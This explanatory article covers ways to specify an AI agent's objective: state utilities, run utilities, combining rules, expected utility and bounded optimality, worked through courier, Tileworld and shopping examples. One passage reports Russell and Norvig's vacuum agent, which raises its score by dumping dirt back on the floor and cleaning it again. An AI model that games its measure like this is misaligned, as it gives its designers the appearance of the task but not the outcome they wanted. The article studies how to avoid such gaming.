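# Ways to specify an agent's objective: utilities over states, utilities over runs, pass-or-fail conditions on runs, and achievement and maintenance tasks

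## What does it mean to tell an agent what to do but not how?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system that acts in some environment without a person directing each step. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, in his introductory chapter *Intelligent Agents*, adds that it acts to meet its design objectives. His definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat, or a background process that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when a message arrives.

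A designer can write a program that fixes what the agent does in each situation the designer foresaw, or state an objective and leave the means open. An objective is a standard for what counts as doing well. It can assign numbers to situations, assign numbers to whole courses of events, or set a condition that a course of events either passes or fails. Different research fields favour different forms, often under different names for the same thing. The choice of form limits what a designer can ask for, and it affects how hard it is to find an agent that complies and what a capable agent then does.

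### Programs and objectives

According to *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024), a lecture course that follows Wooldridge's textbook, the advantage of giving an agent a program is that it will do exactly what its designers told it to do, and no more. The disadvantage is that the designers must think through exactly how the task will go, and the agent has no suitable response when something happens that they did not foresee. Wooldridge considers this a reasonable trade-off for payroll software but a poor one for a space probe on its way to the outer planets, because a ground crew has to follow the craft continually and may be unable to decide quickly enough when something goes wrong.

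He also traces the weakness to two assumptions behind ordinary procedures in a programming language. Such a procedure has a pre-condition (what must be true when it starts) and a post-condition (what will be true when it finishes). The post-condition is in effect the goal, and the procedure gives the steps for reaching it. This works well for a compiler, which takes an input and returns an output while nothing relevant changes around it. But this approach depends on the pre-condition staying true while the procedure runs and the goal still being worth reaching when it ends. Neither assumption is safe where the agent cannot observe everything, where other agents are also at work, or where actions have uncertain effects.

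An agent that follows a fixed list of moves can often fail if its moves are unreliable. Payne (2013), in *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, a course at the University of Liverpool, places an agent on a grid four cells wide and three high, with the goal in the far corner. If every move works, the list "up, up, right, right, right" always reaches the goal. Payne then lets each move go the intended way with probability 0.8 and slip to either side with probability 0.1 each. The probability that all five moves go as intended is 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. The agent can also reach the goal by slipping round the other side, which adds 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008. The list now succeeds slightly less than one time in three, because it contains no instruction for what to do after a slip. An agent that checked its position after each move could correct itself.

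A designer could write out an instruction for every cell on a grid this small, but nobody can list all the cases in an open environment, and this is the main argument for objectives. Payne describes the aim as telling agents what to do without telling them how, and presents it as the last of three stages in the history of programming. In procedural programming, people spell out each step. In declarative programming, they state what they want to achieve and give general facts about the problem, and a built-in mechanism such as a theorem prover works out the rest. With agents, they delegate a high-level goal to a mechanism that embodies some theory of rational action.

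An agent given an objective instead of instructions still needs a program, but a search or learning process can write it. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of slides from George Mason University, separates the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program, which runs on a physical machine and produces that function. The slides for Wooldridge's textbook, *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, give planning software as an example. People supply a goal, a description of the environment and a list of possible actions, and the planner generates a plan. The slides call this "automatic programming".

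The designer gives up the certainty that made programs attractive. Nobody has checked the agent's methods in advance, so much depends on whether the objective describes what the designer wanted. Comparing objectives in this respect requires a model of agents and environments that does not specify how the agent works internally.

### States, actions and runs

The model used here is Wooldridge's. In *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, Wooldridge (2000) used it to study a question he called agent design: given an environment and a task specification, can we construct an agent that will achieve the task in that environment? He later included the model in his textbook. The definitions below follow Leuştean's statement of it.

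The environment is at every instant in one state from a finite set E. A state is a complete condition of the environment at that instant. The agent has a set of actions, Ac, which includes a null action that does nothing. The environment starts in some state, e₀. The agent performs an action, several states may be possible as a result, and exactly one of them comes about, though the agent does not know beforehand which it will be. Then the agent acts again. The record of this exchange is a run:

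e₀ –α₀→ e₁ –α₁→ e₂ –α₂→ …

A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions that begins when the agent starts operating. Other authors call it a history or a trajectory.

The state transformer, a function τ, describes how the environment behaves. It takes a run that ends in an action and returns the set of states that could come next. An environment is then a triple, Env = (E, e₀, τ).

The output of τ is a set, so the environment can be non-deterministic, meaning that the same action can have different effects in what look like the same circumstances. In Wooldridge's example, a thermostat switches on the heating, but the room stays cold because somebody has left the door open. The input to τ is the whole run, not just its last state, so the environment can also depend on history. For example, if a keypad locks for good after three wrong codes, the third wrong code has a different effect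 from the first, even if the keypad looks the same both times. The textbook's model is more general than the simpler one in Wooldridge's chapter, where the possible next states depend only on the present state and the action.

If τ returns the empty set, no state can follow and the run has terminated. Leuştean also counts a run as terminated when it reaches a state in which the agent picks the null action. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Multiagent Systems*, assume that every run terminates, which keeps all runs finite and the sums over them simple. This assumption excludes the agents Wooldridge considers of most interest, which never stop and so have infinite histories.

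The agent, finally, is also a function. It takes a run that ends in a state and returns an action:

Ag : runs ending in a state → Ac

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field in which agents learn from numerical rewards, call such a function a policy. The agent is deterministic because a function always gives the same next action for the same run so far. Most agents of this kind are not reactive, but a reactive agent is the special case in which the action depends only on the current state. A thermostat is reactive because its action depends only on whether the room is warm enough now.

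The set R(Ag, Env) contains every terminated run that agent Ag can produce in environment Env. Each run starts in e₀, each action is the one Ag picks at that point, and each later state is one that τ allows. Two agents with the same set of runs in an environment are behaviourally equivalent there, even if they work differently inside. One might be a table of instructions and the other a planner, and an objective defined on runs could not distinguish them.

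Such an objective leaves out the "how" only in this sense, which is narrower than the slogan suggests. A run records actions as well as states, so an objective can reward or forbid particular actions. It could even accept only runs in which the agent performs one prescribed sequence of actions, which would effectively make it a program. Nebel and colleagues word the slogan more carefully than most, as "what to do, but not how (exactly)".

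The model also assumes that the agent can see which state the environment is in. Wooldridge relaxes this assumption with a function that maps each state to a percept, which is what the agent's sensors deliver. His thermostat example describes the world by whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. This gives four states, but the thermostat has only two percepts, so it cannot distinguish states that differ only in whether Major is Prime Minister. That is harmless here, but it would matter if the objective depended on a difference that the sensors missed.

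### The probability of a run

The state transformer lists what can happen but not how likely it is. For that the model needs probabilities. P(r | Ag, Env) stands for the probability that run r occurs when agent Ag operates in environment Env, and over all the runs in R(Ag, Env) these probabilities add up to 1. For a run that the agent can produce, the probability is a product with one factor for each step:

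P(r | Ag, Env) = P(e₁ | e₀, α₀) × P(e₂ | e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁) × …

Each factor is the chance of the next state given the run so far. In Payne's shorter version, each factor depends only on the latest state and action, which is correct when earlier history makes no difference.

The agent influences the product only through the actions it picks. One of Payne's exercises gets this wrong. In it, two agents take the same action from the same starting state, yet one reaches state e₁ with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. This cannot happen within a single environment, because the state, history and action together determine the probability of each next state.

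The shorter product leads to the Markov decision process, the model that most work on reinforcement learning uses. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of slides from Texas A&M University, lists its parts: states, actions, a transition function from a state and an action to the next state (or to a probability distribution over next states), and a numerical reward for each state and action. The Markov property means that the probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

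Most of this carries over. The states and actions are the same, and the transition function is τ with probabilities added and history removed. A policy in these slides maps states to actions, so it is a reactive agent. If an environment depends on history, a designer can often restore the Markov property by including the relevant history in the state, such as the number of wrong codes entered at the keypad.

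The main difference between Wooldridge's triple (E, e₀, τ) and a Markov decision process is that the triple includes no reward or other objective. A Markov decision process has a built-in objective, which is to maximise reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Wooldridge specifies the task separately, so we can change the form of the objective while keeping the environment and agents fixed.

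### A courier with two moves

For example, we might tell a courier robot to carry a load from a dock to its destination without telling it how. The courier has two moves to do this. The four states are dock, corridor, spill and delivered. The courier starts at the dock, and its actions are fast, slow and wait.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| dock | fast | delivered 0.8, spill 0.2 |
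| dock | slow | corridor 1 |
| dock | wait | dock 1 |
| corridor | slow | delivered 0.9, corridor 0.1 |
| spill | any | delivered 1 |
| delivered | any | delivered 1 |

The fast route sometimes causes a spill, after which the next move completes the delivery. The slow route goes through the corridor, and its second leg sometimes fails to get the courier out. Once the load has been delivered, nothing the courier does can change that. The table omits the actions fast and wait in the corridor because no agent below tries them there.

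The run ends after two moves because τ returns the empty set for any third action. (Strictly, the terminated run includes that third action, but the lists here omit it.) The courier's world depends on history only through this two-move limit, so adding a count of moves to the state would turn that world into an ordinary Markov process.

Three agents will serve for comparison. Fast picks the fast action in every state, Slow picks the slow action, and Idle always waits. These are all the runs they can produce:

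| Agent | Run | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | dock –fast→ delivered –fast→ delivered | 0.8 |
| Fast | dock –fast→ spill –fast→ delivered | 0.2 |
| Slow | dock –slow→ corridor –slow→ delivered | 0.9 |
| Slow | dock –slow→ corridor –slow→ corridor | 0.1 |
| Idle | dock –wait→ dock –wait→ dock | 1 |

The product formula gives the last column. For Slow's first run, the courier reaches the corridor with probability 1 and leaves it with probability 0.9, so the product is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

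All three agents are reactive. An agent that waits once and then goes fast is not, because it is at the dock before both moves but acts differently each time. Describing it therefore requires a function of the run rather than of the current state alone.

Whether one of these agents is better than another depends on the objective, which can take three main forms. A state utility assigns a number to each state, and the agent's task is to bring about states with high numbers. A run utility assigns a single number to each whole run. A run predicate assigns each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. The two most common kinds of run predicate are achievement tasks, in which a run succeeds if it reaches at least one of a set of goal states, and maintenance tasks, in which a run succeeds if it never enters any of a set of bad states.

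## What does scoring single states specify, and what does it leave open?

A state utility is a function u : E → ℝ that assigns each state a real number, with higher numbers for better states. For the courier, the designer might score the dock and the corridor 0 each, delivered 10 and spill −5. These four scores are the whole specification, which includes no routes or actions.

Scores for single states do not yet determine which courier is best. Every run passes through several states, so comparing runs requires a rule that turns the scores along a run into one value. Leuştean lists four possible rules without choosing one: the minimum, the maximum, the sum and the average. Two other common rules are the score of the final state and a sum in which later states count for less. The courier's moves are uncertain, so an agent's value is the average of its runs' values, weighted by each run's probability.

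### Six rules for combining scores

| Rule | Fast | Slow | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Final state | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 5.67 | 3 | 0 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 14.4 | 7.29 | 0 |

For example, Fast totals 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 on a clean run and 0 − 5 + 10 = 5 on a run with a spill, so its expected sum is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17.

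Under the maximum, a run's score is the utility of its best state. This suits a task that is over once something good has happened, such as finding a lost key, but harm before or after the best state does not lower the score. Fast gets the full 10 even when it spills on the way. If a delivered load could still fall off its shelf, a courier that knocked it down would also keep its 10.

The minimum rule scores a run by its lowest-scoring state. It is the only rule in the table that ranks Slow above Fast, but it also ties Idle with Slow, because later good states can't raise the minimum. Every run begins at the dock, which scores 0, so no run can score above 0. If the designer had scored the dock −10, every run would score −10 and a spill would make no difference. Leaving out the starting state reverses the ranking of Slow and Fast. Fast then scores 7 and Slow scores 0, because Fast's clean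 runs contain only the delivered state.

Scoring only the final state suits tasks in which only the outcome matters, such as chess. A spill on the way again does not lower the score, and a delivery on the last possible move scores the same as an early one. The rule assigns no value to an agent that never stops.

The sum counts time, so Fast earns extra for delivering one move earlier. Its weakness is that the total depends on the length of the run. Payne illustrates the sum on his four-by-three grid, where the goal is worth 1 and each ordinary cell −0.04. The five-move route enters four ordinary cells and then the goal, for a total of 0.84 (he does not count the starting cell). The small penalty gives the agent a reason to hurry. If each ordinary cell were worth +0.04 instead, every detour would add to the total, and the agent could always do better by putting off the goal. A penalty that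 is too large can steer the agent away from the goal. The grid has a bad cell, worth −1, just below the goal. Suppose that entering it also ends the run, and that each ordinary cell is worth −3. The route to the goal now totals 1 − 12 = −11, while a four-move route to the bad cell totals −1 − 9 = −10, so the agent does better by heading for the bad cell.

If runs never end, the sum can fail to distinguish better runs from worse ones. A courier whose load stays delivered collects 10 at every step forever, so its total is infinite. A courier that waits a thousand steps before setting out also has an infinite total, so the sum doesn't rank the prompt courier higher.

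Taking the average removes the advantage a run gets just from being longer. The courier's runs all contain three states, so the average is the sum divided by three and the ranking stays the same. When runs can differ in length, though, an agent can gain by stopping early. A run with a single state worth 10 averages 10, and going on to a state worth 8 lowers the average to 9 even though the total rises to 18. On an endless run, the problem is that no finite stretch affects the long-run average, so neither the thousand-step delay nor a single spill changes it.

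Payne mentions discounting, which is the usual remedy in reinforcement learning. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and values a run at

u(e₀) + γu(e₁) + γ²u(e₂) + …

If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the discounted total is finite even for an endless run. With γ = 0.9, a score of 10 at every step adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. But discounting also biases the agent towards the near future. With the same γ, it prefers 10 now to 15 four steps later, because 15 × 0.9⁴ is about 9.8. Harms are discounted at the same rate, so a disaster worth −1,000 fifty steps ahead counts as about −5 today, and the agent would accept it in return for a gain of 6 now. A γ closer to 1 pushes this problem further into the future but doesn't remove it. Discounting has a natural justification when the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, because the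 discounted sum then equals the expected undiscounted sum. Otherwise, the designer has to choose γ as well as the scores.

### What number means "do not spill"?

A designer who dislikes spills can't rely on a score of −5 to prevent them. Fast, which spills one time in five, still wins under five of the six rules. Under the maximum and final-state rules, it would win whatever the penalty, because a spill is never the best or last state of a run.

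Under the sum, a penalty can work if it is large enough. Let s be the score of a spill. Fast's expected total is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (s + 10) = 18 + 0.2s, and Slow's is still 9, so Slow scores higher only if s is below −45. This threshold depends on how often the fast route spills and how much an earlier delivery is worth, so it can't be derived from the instruction "do not spill" alone. If the fast route spilled one time in a hundred, the threshold would be −1,090.

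Choosing an enormous penalty without working out the threshold is safe here only because Slow never spills. If the slow route also had a 1% chance of a spill on its first leg, Slow's expected total would be 9.01 + 0.01s, which falls below Idle's 0 once s is below −901. The courier would then deliver carefully only if s were between about −47 and −901. With a milder score it would rush, and with a harsher one it would stay at the dock. When scores are summed, an agent will accept a bad state whenever the expected gain is big enough.

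A designer who judges each agent on its worst run can avoid exact numbers if a run's value is the maximum, minimum or final score of its states, but not if it is the sum. Russell and Song point out in *Rational Decisions*, a set of Berkeley course slides, that worst-case reasoning depends only on the order of the outcomes, so any change to the numbers that keeps this order leaves the best decision the same. With the maximum, minimum and final state, a run's value is always the score of one of its states, so keeping the order of the states is enough. Under the sum, Fast's worst run totals 5, which beats Slow's worst run at 0. Lowering the spill from −5 to −11 keeps the order of the states, but Fast's worst run now totals −1 and Slow wins.

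Nebel and colleagues raise the general complaint by asking where the numbers come from. People seldom think in utilities, and the courier example shows that a designer who picks a number by feel may not get the behaviour they intended.

### Scoring the floor, not the cleaning

The designer also has to decide what the numbers should measure. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig consider a vacuum-cleaning agent in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (3rd ed., 2010). An agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, a seemingly reasonable measure, can maximise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig recommend giving one point for each clean square at each time step, which is a state utility summed over time steps. More generally, they advise basing the measure on what one wants in the environment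 rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

Suppose two cleaners each take ten actions on a floor with one dirty square. The first alternates between sucking up the dirt and dumping it back, so it cleans the square five times. The second cleans the square once and then rests. The first scores higher, 5 to 1, if the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up, but the second scores higher, 10 to 5, if each cleaner gets a point for every action after which the floor is clean.

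The better measure may be harder to apply. Russell and Norvig note in the first edition of the textbook (1995) that weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Their advice also doesn't settle how to combine the scores. They point out that a cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works energetically and takes long breaks, and they leave open which is better. Using the minimum cleanliness instead of the average would favour whichever cleaner never let the floor get very dirty. The period measured also matters, because a measure that covers only the first hour of the day rewards agents that start fast and then do little.

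Small changes to the scores can also change which agent is best. Russell and Norvig describe a floor with two squares and an agent that cleans the square it is on if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. With one point per clean square per step, over 1,000 steps, no agent can expect to do better. Once both squares are clean, however, it shuttles between them for the rest of its life. If each move costs a point, it throws away half of the two points it earns per step, and an agent that stops when the floor is clean does much better. (Strictly, this is a charge on actions. A state utility can include it only if the state records the last move.)

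Course code from the University of Washington, *The Vacuum World*, gives 100 points for each piece of dirt the agent has vacuumed up, subtracts 1 for each step, and subtracts 1,000 if the agent does not return home. The program counts the dirt the agent is holding, so picking up the same piece twice earns nothing extra. Under this scoring, a detour for one piece of dirt is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 100 steps, and the agent should stay out if returning home would mean giving up more than ten pieces.

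### Why designers use state scores anyway

State utilities are compact. The designer needs only four numbers for the courier, however long it operates, whereas scoring each possible sequence of states separately could take up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, numbers after ten moves. State utilities also cover routes that nobody foresaw. If the courier found a way through a side door, the designer would not have to add anything, provided the route passed through states that already had scores.

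Another advantage, mainly of the sum and the discounted sum, is that an agent can plan one step at a time by working backwards. With one move left, the courier can expect 10 from delivered or from a spill, 9 from the corridor, and 7 from the dock if it goes fast. Before the first move, going fast is therefore worth 0.8 × (10 + 10) + 0.2 × (−5 + 10) = 17, going slow is worth 0 + 9 = 9, and waiting is worth 0 + 7 = 7. The agent doesn't have to list whole runs, because the scores collected so far are the same whatever it does next and so cannot affect the choice. Under the maximum, the agent would have to remember its best score so far, since only a higher one would improve the result.

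### Can local scores express long-term aims?

As Leuştean states it, Wooldridge's main objection is that a state utility attaches values to local states, which makes it difficult to specify a long-term view. This could mean that the agent will be short-sighted, and a suitable rule for combining the utilities answers the objection in that sense. Payne observes that it may be better to give up some immediate reward for more later, and an agent that maximises the sum will do so, passing through any number of bad states if enough good ones follow.

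The objection is stronger if it concerns what the scores can depend on. The delivered state is the same whether or not the courier spilled something on the way, so it has the same score in both cases. Changing the rule for combining scores only partly helps. A plain sum doesn't depend on the order of events, and discounting makes order matter only by giving more weight to whatever comes earlier. Under a sum, some tasks can't be specified by any choice of state scores, as the next section proves.

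The other remedy, state augmentation, is to enlarge the states so that they record the relevant facts about the past. Suppose the designer splits delivered into "delivered clean", worth 10, and "delivered after a spill", worth 0, and scores only the final state. Fast's expected value drops to 0.8 × 10 = 8, while Slow's remains 9. Slow now scores higher without a penalty of −45, and does so whenever a delivery after a spill is worth less than 5, or half as much as a clean one. That threshold still depends on the probabilities, but it is much easier for a person to judge than the size of the penalty.

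Adding a yes-or-no fact about the past to the state can double the number of states, so adding twenty can multiply it by about a million. The designer must also know in advance which facts will matter, and the agent must be able to observe or remember them. If each state recorded everything that had happened since the start, the score of the final state could express any preference between finite runs, but it would in effect be a score on the whole run.

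## What can scores on whole runs say that scores on states cannot?

A run utility is a function u : R → ℝ that assigns one number to each whole run. The designer doesn't need a separate rule for combining the scores of individual states, and the number can depend on anything in the run, including the order of events and the agent's actions. Leuştean considers this form appropriate for agents that must operate on their own for long periods.

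Suppose the designer scores a courier's run 10 if the load arrives without a spill, 4 if it arrives after a spill, and 0 if it does not arrive. No sum of state scores can reproduce even these run scores. Fast's clean run and Slow's successful run both score 10, although Fast arrives a move earlier. The two runs differ only in their middle state, which is delivered for Fast and the corridor for Slow. A sum could make them equal only by giving those two states the same score. Slow's failed run, which ends in the corridor, would then have the same total too, although it should score 0. Discounting doesn't help, because it gives the middle state the same weight in both runs.

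### Expected utility and the optimal agent

The expected utility of an agent is the average score of its runs, with each run weighted by its probability:

EU(Ag, Env) = Σ u(r) × P(r | Ag, Env), summed over all runs r in R(Ag, Env)

Fast has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Slow has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and Idle has 0. An optimal agent is one whose expected utility is the highest in the set AG of all agents:

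Ag_opt = arg max EU(Ag, Env), over all Ag in AG

Slow is the best of the three couriers. It also beats the agent that waits once and then goes fast. That agent scores only 8 because a spill on the last move leaves no time to finish the delivery.

As Nebel and colleagues point out, an optimal agent does best on average, but not necessarily on every run. Slow fails to deliver in one run out of ten, while Fast always delivers but sometimes spills first. A designer who cared most about the worst run would prefer Fast, whose worst run scores 4 compared with Slow's 0. Slow's average is also only slightly higher, and Fast would be optimal if Slow's second leg failed more than 12% of the time instead of 10%.

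### The best agent a machine can run

The definition of an optimal agent doesn't show how to build one, and a machine that can run such an agent may not exist. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate this with tournament chess. The optimal agent would always choose the move that maximises its expected points. A programmer could write an exhaustive search that finds the best move in each position, but on an ordinary computer it would run out of time and lose. The program would not be the optimal agent, even though it computes the right moves, because an agent is a function that has to return its action at the right moment.

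They therefore restrict the comparison to agents that a given machine can run. A bounded-optimal agent for a machine m has the highest expected utility within that smaller set, AGₘ:

Ag_bopt = arg max EU(Ag, Env), over all Ag in AGₘ

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of the programs that play legal chess must have the best expected result. Finding such a program is a separate problem, which Russell and Subramanian do not claim to have solved for chess.

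They do solve some simpler problems. In one example, a machine has three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If the answer is due in 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure would take 3.5 seconds, so the best agent for the same objective would run that one instead.

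Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline like this mainly as a feature of the utility function. The world may look the same just before and just after the deadline, but an action taken after it no longer affects the score. Their utility function can capture this difference because it is defined on whole sequences of states. A score on single states could do so only if each state included the time.

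A utility function can also fall between an unrestricted score on the whole run and a sum over states. For example, a mail-sorting machine receives letters one after another, and each letter starts a new episode that does not depend on the previous one. The utility of the run is the sum of the episodes' utilities, but each episode's utility can depend on the full sequence of states within it. A program that does better on a typical letter therefore does better overall, so the designer can compare programs one letter at a time.

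### Tileworld

A standard example of a run utility comes from the simulation in *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990), where a robot acts in a world that changes unpredictably. Pollack and Ringuette built it to compare strategies for managing an agent's reasoning. They expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment, and experimenters can test this by adjusting both the robot and its world.

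The world is a grid with tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes tiles into holes. Holes appear at random and disappear after a while if they aren't filled. A good agent changes its plan if the hole it is pushing a tile towards vanishes, or if a new hole opens one step away while the original is still three steps off.

Leuştean and Nebel and colleagues, following Wooldridge's textbook, give the utility of a run as

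u(r) = holes filled in r / holes that appeared in r

The result is 1 if the agent filled every hole and 0 if it filled none. If no hole appeared, the designer has to choose a value. The ratio allows for luck, since a plain count of filled holes would favour runs in which many holes happened to open. Experimenters estimate the agent's expected utility by averaging the results of many runs, each with the same fixed number of steps.

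The ratio of holes filled to holes that appeared isn't a sum of state scores. For example, suppose a run has two halves, and the grid and the agent look the same at the halfway point however the first half went. In a good half, one hole appears and the agent fills it. In a bad half, two holes appear and it fills neither. Two good halves score 2/2 = 1, two bad halves score 0/4 = 0, and one of each scores 1/3. Improving the first half from bad to good therefore raises the score by 2/3 if the second half is good, but by only 1/3 if it is bad. If the ratio were a sum of state scores, the gain would be the same in both cases.

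Averaging such ratios gives each run equal weight, however many holes it had, which a designer might not intend. For example, an agent that fills the only hole in one run and none of the nine holes in the next has an average score of 0.5, although it filled only one of the ten holes.

### Two successes and two failures made of the same states

Run utilities can express everything that state utilities can. A state utility together with a rule for combining its scores assigns a number to each run, so the pair is a run utility. Each of the six rules applied to the courier earlier defines a different run utility.

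Whether the converse holds depends on which combining rules we allow. Suppose we score the dock 0, the corridor 1, a spill 2 and delivered 3, and discount by γ = 0.1. The run through a spill to delivery then totals 0 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, and the digits show which states the courier passed through. A lookup table could turn 0.23 into 4, turn 0.03, 0.13 and 0.33 into 10, and turn every other total into 0. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that any function on runs equals some function of a discounted total, if we choose the step scores so that each run has its own total. They acknowledge that the result relies on allowing an arbitrary function of the total, which may limit its practical significance. In the courier's case, the state scores only identify the run, and the lookup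 table is the run utility in another notation.

Ordinary rules for combining state scores cannot reproduce every way of scoring runs. For example, suppose the environment starts in e₀ and moves by chance to e₁ or e₂. Both lead to e₃, where the agent chooses between e₄ and e₅. The task is to visit at least one state from {e₁, e₄} and at least one from {e₂, e₅}.

A shopper needs bread and milk. The first shop has only one of them in stock, and chance decides whether the shopper leaves with bread (e₁) or milk (e₂). The shopper then walks to a second shop (e₃) and can buy bread (e₄) or milk (e₅), but not both.

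| Run | Bread | Milk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ → e₁ → e₃ → e₅ | e₁ | e₅ | success |
| e₀ → e₂ → e₃ → e₄ | e₄ | e₂ | success |
| e₀ → e₁ → e₃ → e₄ | e₁, e₄ | none | failure |
| e₀ → e₂ → e₃ → e₅ | none | e₂, e₅ | failure |

A run utility handles this easily by giving each success 1 and each failure 0. Now suppose that some state utility u, summed along the run, ranks both successes above both failures. The two successes together would then have a higher total than the two failures together. But the successes together contain e₀ twice at the start, e₁ and e₂ once each at the next step, e₃ twice after that, and e₄ and e₅ once each at the end. The failures together contain exactly the same states at the same steps. Both pairs therefore have the total

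2u(e₀) + u(e₁) + u(e₂) + 2u(e₃) + u(e₄) + u(e₅)

This contradicts the assumption, so no such u exists. The proof also covers discounted sums, because discounting multiplies all the scores at a given step by the same factor, which changes both totals equally. It covers averages too, because all four runs have the same length.

The remaining rules fail for simpler reasons. One success and one failure both end in e₅, so scoring only the final state gives them the same score. Every state occurs in at least one failure, so under the maximum, a failure containing the highest-scoring state scores at least as high as any success. Every state also occurs in at least one success, so under the minimum, a success containing the lowest-scoring state scores no higher than any failure.

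The value of the second purchase depends on the first. Milk is worth a lot to a shopper who has bread and little to one who already has milk, but u(e₅) is the same in both cases. If the scores of states are added up, the shopper will buy whichever item has the higher score, whatever is already in the bag. The designer could give e₄ and e₅ equal scores, but then a shopper who always completes the list would score no higher than one who always buys the same item twice.

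An agent also needs memory to succeed at this task every time. A deterministic reactive agent always does the same thing at e₃. If it picks e₅, it succeeds only after e₁, and if it picks e₄, it succeeds only after e₂. An agent that remembers the first shop can succeed every time by picking e₅ after e₁ and e₄ after e₂. If e₁ and e₂ are equally likely, an agent without memory that chooses at random succeeds half the time, whatever odds it uses at e₃.

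A better objective may not help if the agent can't act on it. Subramani and colleagues compare objectives only by how they rank agents whose choices depend on the current state alone, because common reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning produce such agents. With equal odds at the first shop, all these agents have the same expected utility on the shopping task, so the designer would gain nothing by switching to a run utility.

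### Repairing the states

State augmentation can make the task fit a reactive agent and a sum of state scores, but splitting e₃ is only part of the change needed. If the designer replaces e₃ with two states, "e₃ after e₁" and "e₃ after e₂", the environment grows from six states to seven. The current state then shows what the shopper has already bought, so a reactive agent can choose correctly.

Summing state scores still fails, though, because each of the new states occurs once among the successes and once among the failures, so the totals remain equal. The designer also has to split e₄ and e₅ by what came before, making nine states in all. Scoring 1 for "e₅ after e₁" and for "e₄ after e₂", and 0 for everything else, then gives every success a total of 1 and every failure a total of 0. If the designer could score moves as well as states, seven states would be enough, with one point for going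 from "e₃ after e₁" to e₅ and one for going from "e₃ after e₂" to e₄.

Three extra states are easy to add, but a shopping list of ten items needs up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each place, one for every possible set of items in the bag. In Tileworld, the states would have to record how many holes have appeared and how many the agent has filled, so that the designer could score the final state by the fraction of holes filled. If at most 100 holes can appear in a run, each arrangement of the grid needs up to 5,151 versions, one for each possible pair of counts. With no limit on the number of holes, the set of states would be infinite, but Wooldridge's model requires a finite set.

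The designer doesn't have to write out all these states by hand. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the relevant history and assigns rewards based on it (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026).

### Where the numbers on runs come from

People find it hard to state what they want as numbers, and Leuştean lists this as a problem for run utilities too. Ranking the runs is not enough, because expected utility also depends on the differences between scores. If a delivery after a spill were worth 6 to the designer instead of 4, all the courier's runs would stay in the same order, but Fast would have an expected utility of 9.2, which is higher than Slow's.

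Decision theory offers a way to choose the scores. The designer first sets a clean delivery at 10 and no delivery at 0. The designer then finds the probability p at which a guaranteed delivery after a spill is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a clean delivery with probability p and no delivery otherwise. If p is 0.4, the delivery after a spill must score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The judgement is still hard, but people can argue about it because it concerns couriers and loads.

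The method rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which Subramani and colleagues apply to runs. When there are finitely many runs, a person's preferences between gambles over them match the expected value of some run utility if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms. One of the axioms, independence, requires that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

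Some reasonable-sounding requirements break this axiom. For example, a designer might want a clean delivery with a probability of at least 0.8 and be indifferent to anything above that. Suppose the courier tosses a weighted coin at the dock, then acts as Slow with probability x and as Idle otherwise. Its chance of a clean delivery is 0.9x, so it meets the requirement once x reaches about 0.89. But its expected utility is x times Slow's plus (1 − x) times Idle's, which rises steadily until x = 1 if Slow scores higher than Idle and stays constant if they score the same. No run utility gives the step at 0.89 that the designer asked for.

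Subramani and colleagues prove that this kind of limit holds in general. A run utility assigns a value to each run before averaging, but the designer's threshold applies to a probability, which is itself an average over runs. An objective can include the threshold if it applies a further function after averaging. Whether it should is debatable, because someone who accepts the four axioms would say that the designer's indifference above 0.8 is a mistake. A designer who would be even a little happier with 0.9 than with 0.8 does not need a threshold.

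Run utilities are also hard to specify because there are so many runs. The courier has three actions and four states, so each move can extend a run in up to 12 ways, one for each combination of action and next state. After ten moves there could be 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, runs. That is too many to score one at a time, so a usable run utility needs a short description. The courier's scores sort all runs into three kinds, and the Tileworld ratio covers every run with a single formula. Without some such restriction, run utilities exclude no behaviour, since any behaviour maximises at least one of them.

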